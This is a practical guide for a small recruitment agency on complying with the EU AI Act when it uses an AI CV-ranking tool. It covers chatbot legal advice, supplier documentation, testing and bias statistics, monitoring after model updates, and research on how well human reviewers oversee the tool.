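A small firm may find it easier to ask a chatbot. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using a custom version of ChatGPT they built to explain the AI Act to SMEs and other people without legal training. TESSA had special instructions, the researchers' own published guide to the Act, a collection of classified use cases, and human-reviewed updates. It was designed to identify the use, the user's role and the level of risk before giving advice. The researchers compared it with ordinary ChatGPT running on the same model, GPT-5.

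Both chatbots answered 100 questions, ten in each of ten categories that included risk classification, banned practices and the concerns of SMEs. The researchers wrote an expected answer to each question from their guide and official sources. The chatbots' answers were first graded, with the help of a language model, as matching, partly matching or not matching the expected ones. A lawyer with more than five years' experience in AI and data protection then reviewed the grades.

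| Measure | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Full match, AI-assisted review | 90% | 83% |
| Full match, lawyer's review | 71% | 70% |
| Partial match, lawyer's review | 27% | 30% |
| No match, lawyer's review | 2% | 0% |
| Lawyer rated legal accuracy "strong" | 53% | 67% |
| Lawyer rated clarity "strong" | 99% | 92% |
| Lawyer rated the answer "strong" overall | 59% | 75% |
| Consistency score | 0.969 | 0.976 |

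The lawyer's ratings cut TESSA's lead from seven points to one, which is a single answer out of 100. Sillberg and colleagues still describe TESSA's alignment as slightly stronger, but a one-answer difference is too small to support that. TESSA did better on clarity and on practical governance advice, where the lawyer rated 84% of its answers "strong", against 76% for ordinary ChatGPT. It did worse on legal accuracy and made more unsupported assumptions. An agency without a lawyer may therefore trust TESSA's advice because it is clear, even when it is legally wrong.

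The AI-assisted review also scored both systems too high, by 19 points for TESSA and 13 for ordinary ChatGPT. A firm that uses one chatbot to check another's legal advice could be misled in the same way.

To measure consistency, the researchers put each question to each chatbot three times and scored how far the answers agreed on matters such as the risk class and the recommended action. They divided the points by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 would mean complete stability. The score does not measure whether the answers are legally correct. A chatbot could say all three times that a CV tool is not high-risk because a recruiter makes the final decision, and it would score 1 for consistency while being wrong each time.

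Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check its answer, because a stable answer can still be incomplete or wrong. In the study, TESSA's answers were stable on 98 of the 100 questions, but the lawyer found a full match on only 71. At most two of the other 29 can have had unstable answers, so TESSA gave stable but incomplete or wrong answers to at least 27 questions. The same calculation gives at least 28 for ordinary ChatGPT.

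Several features of the study limit what a firm can conclude from it. Only one lawyer gave the final grades, and the other reviewer was the lead researcher. A language model wrote the questions and the lead researcher edited them, so they may be tidier than what a business owner would type. The expected answers drew partly on the same guide that TESSA could consult, which should have helped it, yet it only tied. Sillberg and colleagues report no separate accuracy figure for risk classification. The tests ran from April to June 2026, before the amended Act came into force, and newer models may do better or worse on the current text.

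No small firms took part either, so the study measures the quality of the answers, not whether a firm that reads them classifies its tools correctly. In real use, the answer depends heavily on what the person asks. A recruiter who calls the CV tool "software that helps us organise applications" may get an answer that is accurate for that description but not for the tool itself.

The agency can still use a chatbot to explain a term or find the relevant article, as long as someone then reads the article and the closest example in the guidelines. The provider is a better source for the CV tool, because it has to classify its own product and can answer in writing. The European Commission refers doubtful cases to its service desk and the national authorities. Until a reply arrives, the agency can enter "undecided, treat as high-risk" in the register, with the date and the name of the person waiting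 for it.

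## Supplier evidence, testing and monitoring

The agency can't see how its CV tool performs for other customers or what the developer changed last month. It depends on the supplier for that information, and the supplier may give little detail. Testing the tool on past applications can partly make up for this, as long as the agency repeats the test when the tool changes.

### What the instructions for use must contain

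Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke prints, they must cover at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the deployer can expect, how the provider measured it, and what could lower it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
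- performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- where relevant, what the input data should look like and how to interpret the output
- the human oversight measures
- any changes the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment
- the system's expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates
- where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

The agency should look first for the accuracy figures, the results for groups and the planned changes, because it can't work these out from what the tool shows on screen. The words "when appropriate" give a provider some room to leave out the results for groups, but leaving them out would be hard to defend for a tool that ranks job applicants.

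Article 13 lists topics for the instructions to cover but doesn't set a standard for judging them. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the Act with the needs of people using a hospital system that helps decide which patients can leave intensive care. They note that the Act imposes obligations without concrete technical requirements and pays little attention to the people who operate a system. The owner of the agency can give Ines, who operates its tool, the instructions and ten minutes to find out which jobs the tool covers, when its accuracy drops and how to switch it off. If she can't, the agency should ask the supplier for clearer instructions.

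Providers of recruitment tools must supply these instructions from December 2027, though a tool already on sale may be exempt. From that date, a reseller must also check that the instructions come with the tool before selling it. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct the fault and, where applicable, inform deployers. Until December 2027, the agency has to ask for all of this itself.

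### What model cards and system cards add

The language model inside the CV tool may have its own documents. A model card is a short summary of a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations, as *MetaGAI* (2026) explains. A system card is supposed to cover the whole product, including the software and safeguards around the model, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most focus on the model and leave out components such as access controls and logging. Few record failures and fixes after release.

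A model card is most useful to the agency for the uses it rules out. If the model's developer advises against using it for hiring decisions, the agency should ask the software company why it built a hiring tool on it. But even an excellent card can't show how well the finished tool ranks CVs. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a component for reading CVs may show no bias by itself, yet contribute to discrimination once a developer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off.

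### Questions a non-specialist can ask

A supplier's claim that its tool is "92% accurate" means little unless the buyer knows which cases the supplier tested and what it counted as correct. For example, if 8 of every 100 applicants are qualified, software that rejected everybody would be 92% accurate.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 forms that AI suppliers had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form asks 23 open questions. The middle column below quotes answers from these forms, none of them about CV tools. The right column gives invented examples of answers the agency could use.

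| Question | Answer that doesn't help | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the tool for, and what is it not for? | It can "revolutionize government operations" | Office jobs, with CVs in English or German; we have not tested it on skilled trades |
| How accurate is it, and on what cases? | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | In 80 vacancies at 12 agencies, it left 4% of the qualified applicants off the shortlist |
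| Does it work equally well for different groups? | The supplier relies on "a mandatory human review process" | Shortlisting rates for women and men, with the numbers of people, the date and the tester's name |
| When does it perform badly? | Outcomes "totally depend on the use case" | It often misreads scanned CVs and foreign qualifications |
| What data did you train it on? | Data "collected with proprietary methods" | Applications from 2021 to 2025, mostly for office jobs in two countries |
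| How often does it change? | "Frequently" | Every quarter, with two weeks' notice and a list of changes |

The usable answers contain facts that the agency can compare with its own work. An agency that places welders can tell, without understanding the model, that the tool described in the first row is a poor fit.

A vague answer on the form may be a reason to call the supplier rather than reject it. Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 suppliers and public officials and found that both sides often treated the form as the start of a conversation. A supplier that relies on human review should be able to explain who does the reviewing, what they see and how often they overrule the system. If the reviewers are the agency's own recruiters, the supplier may not have a safeguard of its own.

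### Putting the answers into a contract

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires binds only the provider and its own suppliers, so the agency has to get similar terms through its own contract. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre likewise advises Australian firms to state in their contracts what information they need and when the supplier must update it.

For the CV tool, the agency could ask for five terms:

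- The supplier's written answers form part of the contract.
- The supplier announces changes to the ranking or the underlying model two weeks ahead.
- The agency may test the tool, including with invented CVs.
- The supplier reports faults that other customers have found if they could affect the agency.
- The agency may leave without penalty if an answer proves false or a change makes the tool fail its tests.

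The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers. If it does, a deployer could borrow from those terms.

A firm that pays a monthly subscription may get none of this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines systems that predict which students are at risk, describes how contracts can separate the supplier's technical knowledge from the institution's knowledge of its students. Suppliers also invoke trade secrets to avoid disclosing their methods.

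The agency can still email the questions before it signs and keep the replies. A salesperson's written answer is weaker than a contract term but better than a remembered phone call. If the supplier won't say how often the tool changes, the agency should assume it could change at any time and test accordingly.

### How complete supplier documents are

Recent studies suggest that a buyer will often receive less information than it needs. Of the 39 forms that Kuehnert and colleagues analysed, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data because they said little or nothing about it. Suppliers did better at describing what their product was for, and 16 forms got the top score on this. These companies were trying to sell to governments, so a small agency probably shouldn't expect fuller answers.

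The interviews help explain the gaps. The Coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so suppliers used them partly as advertising. They also worried about legal risk and competitors. Private answers to a customer may therefore be franker than public ones. But in their review of research on hiring software, Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers also often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation.

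Documents about the underlying models have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's design and the measures used to test it. Only about 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% addressed how to interpret the model's behaviour. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated machine-readable lists of contents for about 98,000 models on the same site and found dataset information for 39%. In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß compared model cards with ethical guidelines and found that developers stressed capability and reliability but neglected fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

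*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the largest AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses tended to score higher, so a small firm has reason to ask which model a tool uses.

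*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Only four of the products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. This lack of evidence could soon affect the agency if its writing assistant gains the ability to send emails or search the candidate database.

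Public evidence about an AI product may be thin even when a regulator has reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 691 of these devices, study design was missing for 46.7% and demographic information for 95.5%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations in its sample of 903 devices gave separate data by sex. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a dentist choosing X-ray software has to rely on what is public. Article 13 should help because it requires providers to inform the deployer directly, but the duty hasn't begun, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

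### Testing the tool on past applications

A firm without specialists can run a useful test if it has old cases with known answers. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises setting the criteria for acceptance before testing. For the agency, that means writing down which result would stop the purchase before anyone sees how the tool performs. The test itself could have four steps:

1. Choose 60 past vacancies, across the kinds of job the agency fills, in which the shortlist had room for everyone qualified.
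2. For each vacancy, draw applications at random until two recruiters, reading separately, agree that one meets every essential criterion.
3. Run all the applications for that vacancy through the tool.
4. Count a failure if the tool leaves the chosen applicant off the shortlist.

The reading might take each recruiter a day. The agency has to settle the data protection terms with the supplier before uploading old CVs, because they contain personal data. It should also ask whether the supplier has adjusted the tool using the agency's past decisions, because the tool may then do better on these old cases than on new ones.

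Even if the tool passes all 60 trials, it might still have a fault that the test missed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 trials. If 100 of the agency's 300 weekly applicants are qualified, a 5% failure rate would keep about five qualified applicants off the shortlist every week.

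The agency can use the same reasoning to work out how many trials it needs to find a fault that occurs at a given rate. If a fault affects 2% of cases, any one trial has a 98% chance of missing it. The agency needs 149 trials to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

| Trials, all passed | The failure rate could still be as high as | Chance that a 2% fault would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
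| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 60 | 5% | 70% |
| 149 | 2% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | More than 99% |

Small tests are much better at finding large faults. If the tool failed 10% of qualified applicants, 60 trials would almost certainly include at least one failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to about 8% and gives the agency a specific CV to send to the supplier.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and representative. Results from 60 payroll vacancies can't be applied to forklift drivers. The test takes one applicant from each vacancy because a single wrongly entered criterion could affect every applicant for the same vacancy, so they would not be independent trials.

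### When the shortlist favours men

Suppose that 40 women and 60 men apply for similar office jobs in one month, and the tool shortlists 10 of the women and 21 of the men. The rates are 25% and 35%, so the women's rate is 71% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US guidelines on employee selection, anything below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule has no such status in EU law, but it's an easy way to notice a gap.

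With so few people, the gap could also be chance. A standard test divides the difference between the rates by the size of difference that chance typically produces. Across both groups, the tool shortlisted 31% of applicants, so the calculation is:

z = (0.35 − 0.25) / √(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/40 + 1/60)) ≈ 1.06

By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96. If the tool treated women and men alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 29% of the time. Two more women on the shortlist would have raised the ratio to 0.86, above the threshold.

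The agency should treat this result as unresolved and look more closely, rather than record it as "no bias found". The data are consistent with a tool that favours men by as much as 28 percentage points, or one that favours women by 8.

The agency can start by having two recruiters read the applications of the 69 people the tool left out against the written criteria, with names removed where possible. If qualified women appear in this group much more often than qualified men, the agency has better evidence than the ratio, which ignores qualifications. It may then have a legal duty to suspend the tool.

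The agency also needs more data. If the same rates continued, z would pass 1.96 at about 350 applicants. The agency should set the date of the next calculation in advance, because recalculating every week will eventually produce an alarming result by chance. It should also calculate results separately for different kinds of jobs. If more women apply for the most competitive vacancies, the combined figures could show a gap even though the tool treats men and women alike within each vacancy.

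The tool may not be the cause. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment because the results of a whole process can differ from those of one tool in it. The agency can similarly record how many women and men applied, how many the tool shortlisted and how many the recruiters put forward.

A name-swap test gets more information from a small number of CVs. The agency takes 40 CVs, makes a copy of each with a man's name in place of a woman's, and compares the tool's rankings. The two versions are otherwise identical, so differences in experience can't explain a change in ranking. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites such an experiment, in which language-model screening disadvantaged Black and female-associated names.

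Some tools give slightly different results each time, so the agency should first run the same CVs twice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that auditors can mistake such variation for a real effect. If swapping the name then changes the ranking in ten pairs, and nine of those changes favour the man, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The agency can test for a parental-leave problem the same way, by adding a year's leave to one copy of each CV.

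Free software such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn can calculate fairness measures, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that users have to build the audit procedure around it themselves. A spreadsheet is enough for two groups and 100 applicants.

### How silent updates undo a test

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. If the agency tests in January and the developer replaces the language model in March, the 60 clean trials were run on a version that is no longer in use. *You've Changed* (2025) explains that model updates are often unannounced and can improve some tasks while making others worse. An update can also make the instructions that a software company wrote for the old model less effective, so the company might have to rewrite them even though the new model is better overall.

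To detect changes without inside access, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which 10 companies offer language models to other software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed.

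They found 37 suspected changes, or just under one per endpoint per year. Almost all affected open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The researchers had no official record to confirm their findings, and the method can't tell a new model from new hardware. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

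A hiring tool can change even when its language model does not. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that developers continually update CV readers, ranking methods and cut-offs, while rules on bias audits assume that a system stays the same for a year. Suppliers could at least list planned changes in the documentation, as Article 13 will require. The FDA has a procedure for approving future changes to medical devices in advance, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported a plan for such changes.

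After an update, the agency also can't rely on evidence from its earlier checks. Ines has checked 20 rejected applications on each of eight Fridays and found no qualified person among the 160, which puts the share of qualified people among the rejected below about 1.9%. If the ranking changes the following Monday, she has to start the count again. Even if she finds no qualified person among the next Friday's 20 applications, the share could still be as high as 14%.

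### Monitoring after each update

The law will require the agency to monitor the CV tool, but the agency has to work out how. The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it after every change. Ines could choose 30 old applications for five vacancies, including some that the tool might misread, such as those with a foreign diploma, a two-column layout or a career break. She would save the criteria and the tool's original ranking, and run the set three times at the start to learn how much the order varies when nothing has changed.

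Ines then reruns the test set after each announced update, and on the first Monday of every month in case the supplier has made an unannounced one. The set passes if no qualified applicant has fallen below an unqualified one who used to rank lower. If one has, Ines sends the case to the supplier and reads every rejection for that kind of job until she gets an explanation. If two have, she turns the ranking off. The agency could choose different limits, but it should choose them before the first run, when nobody is under pressure to keep using the tool.

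The fixed set can reveal a change, but it can't measure the failure rate, because Ines picked difficult cases. She also shouldn't give the whole set to the supplier, which could adjust the tool to pass those 30 cases without improving it for anyone else.

A tally of corrections can reveal problems that the test set misses. Whenever a recruiter overrules the ranking, she adds a mark and a short reason to a shared sheet. Suppose recruiters normally change 6 of the 100 shortlist places each week. If that rate held, chance alone would produce 12 or more corrections in about one week in 60. The agency could rerun the test set whenever the weekly tally reaches 12, and stop using the tool if the tally reaches 12 two weeks in a row. A falling tally is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped checking the rankings.

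The writing assistant and the chatbot need less checking. The office manager could ask the chatbot the same ten questions every month and compare its answers, including salary and contract length, with the current vacancies.

### Whether small firms should test at all

A sceptic could object, using the agency's own figures, that sixty trials without a failure can't rule out a 4% failure rate, that 100 applicants are too few to tell whether the tool favours men, and that the next update makes both results out of date. The sample-size problem is even more severe for small minority groups. A firm that treats such a test as proof of safety may be worse off than one that knows it has no evidence.

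The objection is right about rare faults and small groups. It's weaker for gross faults, such as a tool that can't read a common CV layout, which a day of testing will probably expose. For rare faults and small groups, the natural answer is for someone to test on behalf of many firms. If 50 agencies using the same version each contributed 60 independent trials, 3,000 trials without a failure would put the average failure rate below about 0.1%.

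New York City's Local Law 144 is a partial example. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the audit can in some circumstances use data from other employers that use the same tool, or test data where there is too little history. A small employer can therefore rely on evidence it could not gather alone.

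The results so far are discouraging. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and an analysis of 116 audits that found widespread under-reporting. Because the law puts the duties on employers, a supplier may refuse to take part and cite trade secrets. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) adds that auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These are the groups that pooling the data should help. The paper also suggests that some audits may have used data from outside New York, which may not represent local applicants.

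Other forms of sharing already work on a modest scale. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public bodies as members, and its registry lets a supplier answer the 23 questions once for all of them. The Coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so each buyer still has to judge the answers. Chauvin and colleagues showed that outsiders can monitor many models cheaply, but only where the company reveals the model's probabilities. At the prices they used, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

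A recruiters' association could combine these ideas by sending suppliers one set of questions, paying for an independent test and warning members when a tool changes. Suppliers would find it harder to ignore 200 agencies than one. But the association could not test how each agency uses the tool, so only the agency's own checks can catch criteria that a recruiter entered wrongly.

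## Human oversight as a daily task

Some of the CV tool's rankings will be wrong even after careful testing, and a recruiter has to notice them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to make this possible, and Article 26 requires the agency to assign the job to someone competent. Neither article guarantees that a person with 300 rankings to review will catch the mistakes, and experiments suggest that people often miss them. A firm that relies on oversight therefore needs to know how long reviews take and how many errors reviewers find.

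### What Article 14 builds in and what it leaves to staff

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the context and how far the system acts on its own. According to the current text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a setting that blocks automatic rejections, or instruct the agency to have a second recruiter read borderline applications. Writing that instruction takes the provider almost no effort, but following it could take the agency hours every week. The agency should look for such instructions before it buys the system.

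Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. One item concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. The examples in the table apply the list to the CV tool.

| The overseer must be able to | What the developer can build | What is left for the agency's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | A warning when the tool can't read a CV properly | Learn which jobs and layouts cause trouble |
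| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the ranking at first | Read the CV before agreeing with the tool |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons that point to lines in the CV | Know that 40th place may mean "unqualified" or just "less experienced than 39 others" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that moves an applicant up the list | Use it, even with a client waiting on the phone |
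| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button | Decide when to press it, and carry on by hand |

The duty on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and a developer could argue that a reminder on the login screen achieves this. A recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it. An inspector would also struggle to prove that a recruiter had given in, because for many hiring decisions nobody knows the right answer.

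Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. The Act sets no number of reviewers or minimum time per case for recruitment systems.

A European standard may eventually add detail. In August, the German standards body DIN published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with clauses on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias. DIN listed the draft for public enquiry until 7 October, so the agency should treat it as a guide to likely topics rather than as final requirements.

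### Every case, a sample or a stop button

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), describes three degrees of human involvement in its guide to Article 14. People may take part in every decision, which the guide says is often impossible or undesirable. They may instead monitor the system and intervene when necessary, or decide when to use it. A small firm can treat these as three kinds of work that take different amounts of time and achieve different things.

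| | Review of every case | Review of samples | Supervision with power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read each case before the result takes effect | Read some cases at a set time | Watch for warning signs and intervene |
| Main benefit | Corrects individual errors | Reveals a fault or pattern | Limits the damage |
| Main weakness | Takes time and attention | Most errors pass unread | Depends on someone noticing a sign |
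| Use at the agency | Decisions on the CV ranking | Ines's Friday check | The website chatbot |

Reviewing every case takes a lot of time and can still miss errors. At three minutes each, reviewing 300 rankings a week takes 15 hours, which is 40% of one recruiter's 37.5-hour week, or three hours each for five recruiters. If 4% of the rankings are wrong, 12 applicants a week are ranked wrongly. A reviewer who catches half of these errors misses six a week, or about 300 in a 50-week year.

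The owner can reduce the 15 hours only by letting some of the tool's possible mistakes go unchecked. If recruiters review only the 200 of 300 applicants who are rejected, the work takes ten hours, but nobody looks for unqualified people on the shortlist. Reviewing only the applicants just below the cut-off would be quicker still, but it would miss a qualified person whom the tool ranked last because it couldn't read her CV.

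Sampling takes much less time. Suppose that all 12 errors are among the 200 rejections and that Ines's Friday sample is the only review. Reading 20 applications takes her an hour, and the sample contains 1.2 errors on average. If she catches half of the errors she sees, she will find at least one in about 46% of weeks. Over four weeks, the chance that she finds at least one rises to about 92%.

The sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover that the tool has a fault, but it does little to protect each applicant. If Ines checked only the sample, she would correct fewer than one of the 12 errors in an average week. A colleague therefore has to reread all of that week's rejections after even a single failure.

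Neither method suits a chatbot that answers candidates overnight. The office manager can switch it off, but only after someone notices a problem. If the chatbot starts quoting wrong salaries at 2 a.m. and the office manager arrives at nine, candidates could get wrong figures for seven hours. The agency could have the website send an alert whenever a visitor reports a wrong answer, but someone would have to be awake to act on it. If nobody is, a contact form could replace the chatbot overnight.

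### What experiments show about reviewers

Laws often require human oversight without evidence that people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and found that people generally could not provide the oversight expected of them. Letting staff override an algorithm, showing them explanations and training them did not reliably solve the problem.

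The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested oversight with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were based on real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they returned borrowed money. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

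Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions, or from a "fair" AI, which did not. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, a man's gender raised his grade and a woman's lowered hers.

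Participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, than the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

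This happened even though participants resisted the advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this resistance as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. The agency's recruiters could likewise disagree with a tool often and still absorb its bias.

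A more recent paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much closer agreement with AI advice. The researchers gave people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications; two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI advice, and in some conditions they matched its bias to what they had measured in real language models. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds of choices.

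Without AI, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the AI's advice for well-paid jobs was severely biased, participants favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time. When the bias was milder and the AI favoured white candidates for these jobs in about 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. When the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

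The participants were not professional recruiters choosing real colleagues, and all the candidates in the main comparison had men's names. The four qualified candidates were so similar that following the AI was never an obvious mistake in a single round. The bias became visible only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A recruiter who reviews one CV at a time could defend every decision and still produce a biased shortlist, so the agency also needs totals for each group.

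Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the study's original 2,300 rounds, or 15%, because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Some of these participants were probably just not paying attention, but tired recruiters doing one-minute reviews may be inattentive too.

The two experiments had different results on how closely people follow AI, and other research suggests that the conditions explain much of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in another four. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. The other four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the effect seems to vary with the task,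 the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

Text from a language model is harder to review than a ranking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversational, complex and varied output makes over-reliance harder to measure and reduce. A recruiter either follows a ranking or doesn't, but if the CV tool also writes a summary that leaves out a candidate's two years of payroll work, she may never know anything is missing. Researchers call missing a problem the tool didn't flag an error of omission, and distinguish it from an error of commission, which is following wrong advice.

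### What training, explanations and a first judgement change

The evidence for training is thin. In the CV experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations and often forms part of workplace bias training. This seemed to make them 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about a job. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the agency shouldn't expect a short bias course to fix the problem.

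It is hard to give people meaningful help in checking a mostly accurate system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found this in two studies of human judges who could see the answers of an AI that was usually right. A recruiter who has seen 50 good rankings has sensible reasons to trust the next one, and that trust makes a mistake easier to miss.

Training on the specific tool is more promising than general warnings, though the experiments do not prove that it works. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises that overseers learn where a system fails and when to intervene. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The agency could address both concerns with a one-hour exercise in which each recruiter judges ten old applications, three of which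 the tool had ranked badly, and hears the correct answer after each one.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations of an AI's answers sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. "No forklift licence found" is a useful explanation because a recruiter can look for the licence in ten seconds, while "Low overall fit: 62 out of 100" gives her nothing to check. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's "limited alignment with the role" may be worse, since *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

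Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Green also considers it promising. At the agency, a recruiter would mark an applicant as "meets the criteria" or "doesn't meet them" before opening the ranking. If her mark and the ranking conflicted, she would reread the CV and write one line about her final decision.

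This loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the recruiter still has to read the CV properly. The agency could require a first judgement for every rejection in vacancies with few applicants, and for a random fifth of rejections in other vacancies. Ines's Friday check already works this way.

It is less clear how much extra time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the earlier evidence on time pressure as mixed. Three minutes per CV is therefore an assumption to test rather than a safe minimum.

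### Measuring the reviewer with known errors

The capacity calculation used a guess that a reviewer catches half of the errors. The agency can replace this guess with a measured rate by inserting cases with known answers. AESIA's guide lists a similar measure, called "forced error", under awareness.

The office manager invents CVs that clearly meet the criteria for a vacancy, and Tomas confirms that they do. Some have the same awkward features as the CVs in Ines's fixed test set, because real errors are likely to involve these features. The office manager then uses the tool's override function to move the invented applicants to the bottom of the ranking. Recruiters know that these tests happen, but not when. The office manager keeps a list of the invented applicants and removes them before the agency contacts anyone or sends a client a shortlist.

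Five planted errors a month give 20 in four months. Suppose that the recruiters catch 14 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson score interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.7, n is the 20 cases and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the tool makes 12 errors a week, reviewers would miss about six at a 48% catch rate and about two at 85%.

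| Caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

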